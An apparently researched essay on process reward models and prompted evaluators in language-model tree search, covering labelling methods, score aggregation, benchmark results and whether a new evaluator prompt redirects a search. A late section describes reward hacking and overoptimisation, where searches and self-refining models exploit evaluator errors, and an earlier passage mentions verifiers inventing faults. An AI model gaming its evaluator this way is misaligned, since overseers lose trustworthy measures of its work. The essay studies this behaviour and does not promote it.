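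A search that samples at random will make some different choices when rerun with the same prompt, so the test has to start with an unchanged rerun. If that rerun alters the choice on 12 of 100 problems and a new prompt alters it on 15, the new prompt has had very little effect. The candidates also have to differ in the relevant way, since an instruction to prefer short proofs can't matter if every proposed proof is equally long. Accuracy is a poor measure of change because two evaluators can choose different solutions and still be right equally often.

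### Step labels from people

A PRM reads a problem and a partial solution and outputs a score for the latest step. Developers usually start from a language model and train it on solutions with labelled steps. If $y_i$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and $r_i$ is the model's score for that step, training maximises

$$\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big],$$

which pushes scores up on good steps and down on bad ones. The objective therefore comes from whoever, or whatever, decides which steps are good.

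For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by a version of GPT-4. The labellers had the correct final answer but no worked solution. They marked a step "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, "positive" if it also made progress, and "negative" otherwise. In most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step. They mainly labelled convincing failures, which were solutions that the current process reward model (PRM) scored highly despite a wrong final answer, because the PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each.

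The finished process reward model picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems, choosing from 1,860 samples per problem. On 234 questions from newer exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it chose from 100 samples per question and was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for majority voting and 63.8% for an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are right.

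Different PRMs use different rules for labelling steps. The earlier Game of 24 step 4 × 9 = 36 is true but puts 24 out of reach. Lightman and colleagues' rules would probably label this step neutral, which covers poor suggestions that are technically valid, and their PRM counted neutral steps as good. The written criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025) also accept a step in the wrong direction if it is a logical approach. But *AutoPRM* (2024) uses an older rule that counts a step as an error if it is wrong or if the right answer can't be reached without revising it, so an annotator following that rule would reject 4 × 9 = 36.

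### Labels from eight continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates labels by sampling instead. A model called the completer continues each partial solution several times, and a program checks the final answers against the answer key. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and a hard label is 1 if any of them do and 0 otherwise.

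Suppose a solution has five steps, and the completer writes eight continuations from the end of each:

| Step | Continuations that reach the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The labels suggest that the mistake is in step 4, but they could be wrong in either direction. If step 4 is correct but the completer succeeds from there only 10% of the time, all eight continuations fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. If step 3 contains a mistake but the completer still reaches the right answer 5% of the time, at least one of eight succeeds with probability $1-0.95^8$, or 34%. Using 32 continuations would cut the chance of the first error to 3% but raise the chance of the second to 81%.

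This probably explains a surprising result from Wang and colleagues, who checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations but became less accurate with more, while soft labels kept improving. Larger completer models also produced better labels, so a label partly measures what its particular completer can finish.

*SCAN* (2025) treats noise and heavy computation as the main problems with this method. Labelling Wang and colleagues' roughly 440,000 training solutions would take about 17.6 million continuations, assuming five steps per solution and eight continuations per step. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) reduce wasted computation by starting with six continuations and adding more, up to 32, only where the estimate is uncertain. They report 76.2% accuracy on MATH500 when their PRM guides a small model, but they also list MATH500 as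 a source of the PRM's training problems, so that figure is hard to interpret.

A third source of labels is a formal checker. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) labels steps in logic problems with Z3, a program that can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. This method needs no answer key or continuations, but it only works where a program can translate each step into logic.

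### Correct so far, or likely to succeed

A formal checker labels a step by whether it is correct, while continuations from that step measure whether success is likely. An evaluator with one of these objectives can accept a step that one with the other would reject, as with 4 × 9 = 36.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the name PRM for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, and call a model that predicts future success a value model. By these definitions, training on continuations produces something closer to a value model.

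They also ran a fairly well-controlled test of the evaluator's weights. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model twice on 860,000 solutions, once with labels from continuations and once with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that they prompted to check every step. They trained a third version on human labels from Lightman and colleagues' smaller dataset. Each PRM then chose among eight solutions to each problem from seven problem sets.

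| Source of labels | Training solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Prompted model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

ProcessBench (Zheng et al., 2024) tests whether an evaluator can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there isn't one. The score is $F_1 = 2ab/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which the evaluator locates the first error and $b$ is the share of correct solutions it passes, so an evaluator that passes every solution scores zero.

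The labels rank in opposite orders on the two measures. The best-of-8 differences are small, and majority voting beat all three PRMs with 66.2%, but the ProcessBench differences are too large to ignore. Zhang and colleagues point out that models often reach right answers through flawed steps, especially on hard problems. An evaluator that rejects those solutions is judging the steps correctly, but it loses points when only the answer counts.

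A tree search needs a prediction of success, so a low ProcessBench score doesn't show that a PRM trained on continuations would guide a search badly. The score matters more to someone who wants a sound argument. The difference between predicting success and judging correctness may also explain part of Cinquin and colleagues' finding that PRM scores early in a solution were only weakly related to the final answer. They used one of Zhang and colleagues' released PRMs, whose training labels had been filtered to locate errors. A model that judges correctness can't lower a score for a mistake the solution hasn't made yet, so even if it judged every early step correctly, its scores wouldn't fully predict the outcome.

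Despite their name, four of the public process reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined had largely learned to judge answers rather than the process. Each gave its lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train for a different objective again, whether the current argument contains an unresolved error. For every step, their PRM estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that it breaks a valid argument and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs an invalid one. The probability that the argument is valid is then

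$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t.$$

If an argument is valid with probability 0.9 and the next step has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the score drops to 0.185. A correction with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.7$ raises it to 0.75. A score that can recover suits models that correct their own mistakes. Lightman and colleagues' labels stop at the first error, so they contain no examples of a repair. The PRM has to learn about repairs mainly from a second set of solutions, which have labels only for the final answer. Gan and colleagues report an average improvement of 5.6% over Zhang and colleagues' PRM in beam search, but their PRM starts from a newer Qwen model, which may account for some of the improvement.

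### Turning step scores into one score

To compare finished solutions, the code has to reduce each list of step scores to a single number. The choice of rule can decide the winner:

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 six times | **0.90** | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.85 | **0.72** | 0.85 |
| C | 0.6, 0.7, 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.41 | **0.97** |

The right rule depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and B should win. If each score is the chance of eventual success, the last one already takes the earlier steps into account, and C should win. Multiplying the scores would then count the same doubt several times, so solution A would get 0.53 although its estimated chance of success was 90%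 at every step.

Zhang and colleagues' results mostly fit this reasoning. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on continuations, while the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a prompted model. In practice, sensible rules often give similar accuracy. Lightman and colleagues' PRM solved 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a difference of three problems. Cinquin and colleagues tried six rules for best-of-8, and the last score, minimum, average and product all gave between 72.0% and 72.7%. The sum gave 67.6%, probably because it rewards extra steps, and the maximum gave 68.8% because one good step can earn a solution a high score however many of its other steps are bad. Cinquin and colleagues slightly prefer the last score, but Zhang and colleagues recommend the product for this type of PRM.

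### Prompted and trained evaluators on ProcessBench

Zhang and colleagues also compared prompted models with trained PRMs on ProcessBench. The table shows scores on the easiest and hardest of the benchmark's four problem sets and the average over all four.

| Evaluator | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
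| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted reasoning model | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted reasoning model | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on human labels, 7B | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |

Training can make a small evaluator better than a larger prompted one. The 7B Qwen PRM beat the prompted 72B model that had helped to label its training data. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if that model's judgment and the results of the continuations put the error in the same place. This filter had removed about 60% of the data in an earlier trial. Requiring the two methods to agree seems to have produced better labels than either method did alone.

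But o1-mini, which wasn't trained on step labels for this purpose, beat every PRM. This OpenAI model reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o, which doesn't, scored 26 points lower. So working through the solution may matter more for an evaluator than being trained as a PRM. These results date from January 2025, and newer reasoning models probably do better.

The average can hide a weakness that matters for search. On OlympiadBench, another of the four sets, QwQ located the first error in 61.4% of flawed solutions, compared with 38.7% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. But QwQ accepted only 54.6% of the error-free ones, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 92.6%. A search that dropped every branch QwQ rejected would lose many good ones.

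### Outside the training domain

A PRM learns from particular kinds of problem, so its scores may be much less informative on other kinds. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes how reward models in general train on a finite set of texts and have to extrapolate as optimisation moves towards texts unlike them. Even within mathematics, the scores from Cinquin and colleagues' PRM predicted correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, which were in its training data, than on other datasets.

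Prompted evaluators don't necessarily beat trained ones, even on subjects the latter don't specialise in. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares several ways of picking one of 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B wrote to each problem. The second column below covers GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which none of the trained evaluators specialise in.

| How the answer was picked | MATH-500 | GPQA |
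|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the 12 | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B scoring its own solutions | 93.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 92.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 94.6% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B, an outcome reward model | 95.6% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B, which reasons before scoring | 93.6% | 26.8% |
| Vote of four different models | 96.6% | 35.9% |

All the evaluators scored below a majority vote on GPQA, and the prompted one scored lowest. But GPQA questions have four options, so the generator's 33% is only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing, which gives a selector little basis for choosing among its answers. The result is better evidence against relying on mathematics PRMs in science than for a ranking of the alternatives.

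The vote of four models in the last row has no evaluator. The models' tendencies and the code that counts their answers determine its objective, so the vote fails when the models make the same mistake. All four chose the same wrong answer on 3% of the GPQA questions.

Outside mathematics, it can also be unclear what a good step is. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for answering questions with a search engine, using labels from a reasoning model. The researchers' own labels agreed with the model's on 84% of steps in a sample. A frontier model also audited the labels. Its agreement with them, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.82 on steps that gave an answer but 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps. The labels for intermediate steps depend on whether a passage adds "new useful information", which requires a lot of judgment.

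### Cost and changing the goal

Once trained, a PRM takes little compute to run, because it can score every step of a finished solution in one pass without generating text. A prompted evaluator usually generates a verdict, and one that reasons first may generate far more text than the step it is judging. The beam search in the earlier example scores 320 partial solutions. If a reasoning evaluator generated 2,000 tokens for each, the total would be 640,000 tokens, enough for 1,280 complete answers of 500 tokens. The evaluator would have to be very good to beat sampling those extra answers. For best-of-32, it would generate only 64,000 tokens, since it would score just 32 answers.

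A prompted evaluator is much easier to give a new goal than a PRM. A user can edit its instructions in a minute, though the search may or may not follow them. A PRM needs new labels and more training. If a prompted model writes those labels, a user can set the new goal by editing its prompt, but training fixes that goal in the PRM's weights, so later edits have no effect until someone generates new labels and retrains the PRM.

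Some goals can be written as code instead. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks steps against contracts, which are rules that a program derives from each operation's declared input and output types. These checks need no step labels, and a persuasive explanation can't change their results. But they cover only what the declared types describe, so a step could have the right type and still be useless.

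### Evaluators that combine both

Several recent evaluators are trained models that also work from written criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which reads a question and candidate answers and writes principles for judging them. It then criticises and scores each answer against those principles. Training rewarded the model when its scores agreed with existing data about which answer was better. A user could inspect or replace the principles, but the model's weights determine which principles it tends to write and how it applies them. A principle that contradicted the preferences in its training data might have little effect on the scores.

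*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier for complete mathematical proofs. The verifier's prompt includes rules for grading a rigorous proof 1, one with minor gaps 0.5 and one with a fatal flaw 0. DeepSeek trained it to match grades from human experts. A verifier could learn to give the right grade while inventing faults to justify it, so another model checks whether the faults it lists are real.

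The verifier may not depend much on those rules, even though they are in its prompt. If the rules stay the same throughout training, the model can earn its reward by learning the standard and ignoring the text. DeepSeek-GRM at least gets different principles for different questions. Only an experiment that changes the rules and keeps the proofs fixed could show how much either model relies on the text in its prompt.

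| Evaluator | What the weights hold | What the prompt holds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted chat model | General knowledge and biases | The criteria |
| Prompted reasoning model | The same, plus a habit of checking | The criteria |
| Ordinary PRM | The criteria and the skill to apply them | Only the problem and the steps |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Preferences between answers, and the skill of writing principles | The answers and the principles it has written |
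| DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier | The experts' grading standard | The grading rules and the proof |

DeepSeek also used the verifier's grades to train the proposer, the model that writes the proofs, so part of the objective is built into the proposer itself. If the verifier's rules later changed, the proposer would still tend to write the kind of proof that the old rules rewarded, and the search would have to choose among those.

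## Whether a new evaluator prompt retargets the search

Rewriting an evaluator's prompt gives the search a new goal only if four conditions hold. The evaluator has to interpret the new goal correctly. Its scores on partial solutions have to track that goal. The proposer has to generate steps that serve it. And the scores have to stay accurate when the search selects strongly for high scores, because a search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, including those the evaluator has mistakenly overrated.

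### Changing the target from 24 to 13

Game of 24 is a good first test because a program can check every verdict. In the game with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the first step 4 × 9 = 36 leaves numbers that can't make 24 but can make 13, since 36 − 10 − 13 = 13. The table gives the correct verdicts for both targets on the six first steps from the earlier trace.

| Proposed step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? | Can they make 13? |
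|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 9 13 | Yes | No |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3 4 9 | Yes | No |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4 4 10 | Yes | No |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 10 13 | No | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10 13 13 | No | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10 13 36 | No | Yes |

With 13 as the target, the three best steps become dead ends, and the step at the bottom becomes the only one of the six worth keeping. If a user changed the final test but not the evaluator's prompt, the search in the trace would drop that step in the first round. If the evaluator judged the steps correctly for 13, that step would score 60 and the others 0.003, without any change to the list of proposals.

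So a new evaluator goal can redirect a search, at least if the verdicts are right. Getting them right takes more than replacing one number. Hugging Face's *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) reproduces four of the published prompts for this game. The prompts for scoring the remaining numbers, writing the final expression, and judging that expression all contain the number 24, but the propose prompt doesn't.

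The scoring prompt includes the target, 24, in its heading and again in its worked examples. Three of the eight examples end in "sure" because their numbers make 24, so changing only the heading would leave the examples contradicting it. Correcting the verdicts for a target of 13 isn't enough either, because none of the eight sets of numbers can make 13. All eight verdicts would be "impossible", and a model that copied the pattern might reject everything, so the user has to find new numbers.

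One of the examples also rejects 10, 10 and 11 because they are "all too big", a rule of thumb that works badly for the new target. The numbers 10, 13 and 36 are even bigger, but they reach 13 by subtraction (36 − 13 − 10 = 13), so a model that applied the rule to them would discard the only useful branch.

The code needs editing too. In Hugging Face's version, the program compares the last remaining number with 24 to decide when to request a final expression. If the number is 13, the program requests another arithmetic step instead. It then gives a score of zero to any state with four lines and no answer. A search with a perfect new evaluator prompt could therefore find 36 − 10 − 13 and discard it at the last stage. These edits are small, but several are outside the evaluator's prompt, which is only one of the four places an objective can be specified.

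The writing task is easier to redirect. Its proposer's prompt contains the whole instruction, including the sentences that must end each paragraph, so changing that instruction gives the proposer the new goal.

### Whether the evaluator applies the new goal

On small arithmetic problems, a model very likely understands a new target. When Hugging Face's example program had GPT-4 evaluate the numbers 2 and 7 three times, the model wrote each time that they make 9, 14 and 5, among other results, and concluded "impossible". If the target were 14, the same working would support "sure", because only the conclusion depends on the target.

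The evaluator's understanding is less certain when the goal is unfamiliar. When Stechly and colleagues disguised the familiar names in Blocksworld, GPT-4 went from rejecting some correct plans to rejecting nearly all of them. Current models probably do better, but an evaluator may still handle a new goal worse than the old one.

A user can check whether the evaluator can apply a new goal by having it judge finished solutions with known answers, such as ten expressions that make 13 and ten that make 24. Passing wouldn't show that it can score partial solutions. For example, if the goal changes from finding any valid proof to finding the shortest one, two finished proofs can be compared by counting their lines, but to score unfinished proofs the evaluator has to predict how many more lines each needs.

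The evaluator may also understand each part of a goal but weight the parts in its own way. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested this with Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers from two chatbots. They prompted the judge to rate each answer on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, then give an overall preference. They didn't specify how much each criterion should count.

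Averaged over four judges, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness and 0.114 with conciseness. These figures don't prove that style determined the verdicts, because they compare scores for whole chatbots, and a better chatbot could score higher on several criteria at once. A judge that liked an answer for some other reason might also have given it a high style score to match.

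A second experiment avoids that problem because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues altered all of the highest-scoring model's answers in one respect and measured how far the model's score fell with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
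| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A sarcastic tone lowered the score about seven times as much as a factual error did. Sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects only one fact, but few users would want them weighted this way. The result for compressed answers is stranger. The judge scored them much lower even though conciseness was one of the five criteria in its prompt, perhaps because compression made them seem less complete.

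This doesn't mean that judges ignore their instructions. In a separate check with one judge, Feuer and colleagues found that the judge's prompt template and the choice of baseline chatbot affected the results most. The prompt also left the weights open, so the judges weren't disobeying it when they chose their own. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and a current reasoning model might apply explicit weights much more faithfully. The experiments also covered finished chat answers, not steps in a search.

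Still, the results suggest why an evaluator could respond to a new prompt without changing what the search does. Suppose an evaluator's score is a mixture of habit and instruction, with a share $\lambda$ coming from the instruction. By habit it counts only style. The new instruction gives 80% of the weight to brevity and 20% to style. Plan A has a style score of 0.9 and a brevity score of 0.2, while plan B has 0.5 and 0.9. Then

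$$S_A = 0.9(1-\lambda) + 0.34\lambda, \qquad S_B = 0.5(1-\lambda) + 0.82\lambda.$$

The user wants plan B, but the search picks it over plan A only when $\lambda$ is above 0.45. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the new instruction narrows plan A's lead from 0.40 to 0.14, and the search still picks plan A. Someone who looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that the prompt had worked.

### When the proposer lacks the right steps

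The propose prompt doesn't mention a goal, which helped when the target was 13 because GPT-4 could list the same steps for either target. But GPT-4 doesn't list every possible step, and a step that is useless for one goal may be essential for another.

Hugging Face's example run contains such a case. Given 1, 2 and 8, GPT-4 proposed six next steps. They included 1 + 2 = 3, the only first step that leads to 24, but not 2 × 8 = 16. If the target had been 17, the only solution would have been 2 × 8 + 1, and no evaluator could have selected its first step from that list. The same proposals can therefore be sufficient for one target and not for another. One list doesn't show that GPT-4 favoured steps leading to 24, and another run might have included 2 × 8.

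Retargeting the search is harder when the new goal needs a different kind of step. Suppose the user allows powers and changes the target to 100. If 2 and 10 are left, an evaluator that applies the new rules correctly should answer "sure", because 10² = 100. But the propose prompt's one worked example shows only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which can turn 2 and 10 only into 12, 8, −8, 20, 5 or 0.2. The prompt doesn't forbid powers, so GPT-4 might occasionally propose one. If it doesn't, the search gives its highest score to a state from which it can't reach 100.

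The search can also fail because the model rarely proposes steps that serve the new goal. In the earlier ten-step problem, the model proposed a right step 30% of the time, and a checker with error rates of 10% needed about 295 proposals to find a solution. Suppose right steps for the new goal are ten times rarer, at 3%, and the checker is as accurate as before. By the same formula, the search needs about 340 million proposals, because only 22% of the accepted steps are right. That makes it useless even though the evaluator follows its new instructions. A perfect checker would need only about 333 proposals, so rare steps do the most harm when the evaluator makes some mistakes, as real ones do.

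The obvious remedy is to give the proposer the new goal as well. This is easy, and a wrapper that sends one written goal to both models could still count as retargetable, since the user changes only the goal specification. But the proposer may then cause most of the change in the output. A model given a new instruction will usually write different steps without any search, so a better result wouldn't show that the evaluator had redirected the search.

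### Selecting hard on the scores

An evaluator can be accurate on ordinary answers and fail on the ones a search selects. Suppose 2% of a model's answers meet a new goal, and another 0.1% don't meet it but contain something that the evaluator badly overrates. The evaluator ranks the overrated answers highest, the good ones next and everything else below them. Best-of-$N$ succeeds if the sample contains at least one good answer and no overrated one, which has probability

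$$0.999^N - 0.979^N.$$

| Answers sampled | Chance of returning a good one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 150 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | Almost 0% |

The score of the chosen answer never falls as the sample grows, so a drop in the success rate doesn't show up in the scores. A user who tested this evaluator on 100 ordinary answers would have about a 90% chance of finding no overrated ones.

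Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this pattern, called overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The stand-in's score rose at first and later fell, although the imitations' scores kept rising. For best-of-$N$, they fitted the curve

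$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in the stand-in's score, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given reward model, and $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's ordinary output. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Going from 10 samples to 10,000 raises $d$ only from 1.2 to 2.9, so best-of-$N$ approaches the peak slowly. Tree search, which selects again at every level, might pass the peak sooner. The repetitive and very short solutions from Snell and colleagues' beam searches look like examples of this.

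Written instructions don't remove the problem. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model repeatedly revise essays using grades and comments from an evaluator running on the same model. As the revisions continued, the evaluator's grades diverged from human judgements. The extent of the divergence depended on the model's size and on how much context the writer and evaluator shared. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

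Feuer and colleagues describe a similar result of training. In their tests, a fine-tuned model with eight billion parameters ranked above a version of GPT-4, which they attribute to its verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers. If an evaluator rewarded this style at every step, the style could dominate a search too, regardless of the goal in the prompt.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022) that designing a planner to seek high ratings is itself a mistake, because such a planner gains just as much from a bad plan that the grader overrates as from a good plan. A stronger planner is better at finding both, so the grader has to be reliable even on the plans it is most likely to misjudge. Turner would rather build systems that pursue the outcome itself than systems that pursue a grader's rating of their plans. A tree search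 guided by a prompted evaluator is the second kind of system, since its program picks whatever the evaluator scores highest.

This matters more when the search is stronger. A wrapper that compares a few hundred steps written by a language model searches only a small part of all possible text, and ordinary samples rarely contain the strange inputs that fool an evaluator completely. In the table above, selection did more good than harm up to about 150 samples. The risk is higher when the proposer receives the evaluator's comments, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment, because the proposer can then tailor its text to that evaluator.

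A reliable goal test also limits the damage by rejecting answers the evaluator overrates, but the test has to match the new goal. Changing the target to 13 means changing one number in the test, but nobody has a reliable test for "make this essay more persuasive".

### Retargeting a search inside a network

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) makes a more ambitious proposal, to redirect a search inside a trained network by replacing its goal. Researchers would first find the network's internal representation of something they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then find the network's general-purpose search process and set its goal to that representation. This assumes the network contains both, and that researchers have tools good enough to find and edit them.

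The method is attractive because it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, where a network learns to pursue something other than the objective its developers trained it on. Wentworth accepts that somebody still has to choose the right goal. He also doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

One commenter objected that a network has too little compute to compare huge numbers of plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but the result would then depend mostly on which plans it generated. Choosing the best of ten plans adds at most 3.3 bits of selection, and choosing the best of a million adds at most 20. If fewer than one plan in a million serves the new goal, replacing the goal will usually achieve nothing. Language-model wrappers have the same weakness when the proposer rarely suggests suitable steps.

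The same commenter pointed out that retargeting a search such as A* means changing its heuristic as well as its goal. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised ways of judging who is winning. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, those judgements would no longer help, and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain more, so keeping all eight for as long as possible would be a better example of a new goal. This second commenter expected specialised heuristics to multiply the speed of a search, so a general method could be far too slow to compete.

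Wentworth again answered that a search can get new heuristics by relaxing the problem, and can reuse many of its old ones. In response to the objection about subgoals, Wentworth noted that a search often calls itself on smaller problems, and that those calls need their own temporary goals. Wentworth would therefore replace only the goal of the outermost call and let the search set the rest. The first commenter accepted that a network could work this way, but still expected most systems to rely on heuristics tuned to their training, with search in a minor role.

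A wrapper avoids the hardest part of the proposal, because its search is ordinary code and its goal is text that anyone can edit. The objection about heuristics applies more to a PRM than to a prompted evaluator. A PRM is like Stockfish's evaluation, since its training has fixed what it rewards. A prompted evaluator can judge by a new goal, but the worked examples in its prompt are small heuristics for the old one, such as the example where the numbers were "all too big".

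Subgoals are a problem for wrappers too. In Game of 24, the proposer is never given the final goal, so it can't choose intermediate numbers that suit a new target. The search still works because there are so few possible steps. A proposer planning a long piece of research would have to be given the purpose of the research.

### A test that changes only the evaluator's goal

The experiments on Tree of Thoughts don't settle the question, because they changed the models or parts of the search and kept the target at 24. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could select several hundred sets of four numbers that can make both 24 and some other target, and have a program work out which targets every possible state can reach. They would then run the search with four combinations of prompts:

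| Proposer's goal | Evaluator's goal | What a higher success rate on the new target would show |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | This is the baseline |
| Old | New | The evaluator redirects the search by itself |
| New | Old | The proposer finds the new goal despite the evaluator |
| New | New | The two prompts redirect the search together |

The published propose prompt doesn't include a target, so the researchers would need to add one. In all four runs, they would also have to use the new target in the final test and in the code that detects a finished game. Otherwise the program could reject correct answers and make a good evaluator appear to perform badly. For the first level of the tree, they could record one list of proposals per game and score it with both evaluator prompts, so that chance differences between lists wouldn't affect the result.

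A simple measure compares the new evaluator prompt with the best that any evaluator could achieve. Let $s_{\text{old}}$ be the share of games in which the search reaches the new target with the old evaluator prompt, $s_{\text{new}}$ the share with the new prompt, and $s_{\text{exact}}$ the share when a program supplies perfect verdicts. The proposer's prompt stays the same in all three. Then

$$\text{retargeting} = \frac{s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}}{s_{\text{exact}} - s_{\text{old}}}.$$

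If the shares were 50% for the new prompt, 8% for the old prompt and 68% for the perfect verdicts, the new prompt would have achieved (50 − 8)/(68 − 8), or 70%, of the possible improvement. The search would fail in 32% of games even with perfect verdicts, probably because the proposer left out a necessary step. Changing only the heading of the scoring prompt, and keeping its worked examples, would show how much of the goal comes from the examples.

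Arithmetic would still be a favourable case. Travel planning would be harder but still easy to check. Researchers could instruct the evaluator to judge partial itineraries by whether they lead to the cheapest trip, the fastest trip or the one with the fewest changes, and a program could calculate all three from a timetable. They could then widen the search from five candidates per step to fifty and five hundred. If the evaluator's scores with the cheapest-trip prompt kept rising while the trips stopped getting cheaper, the search would have begun to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.
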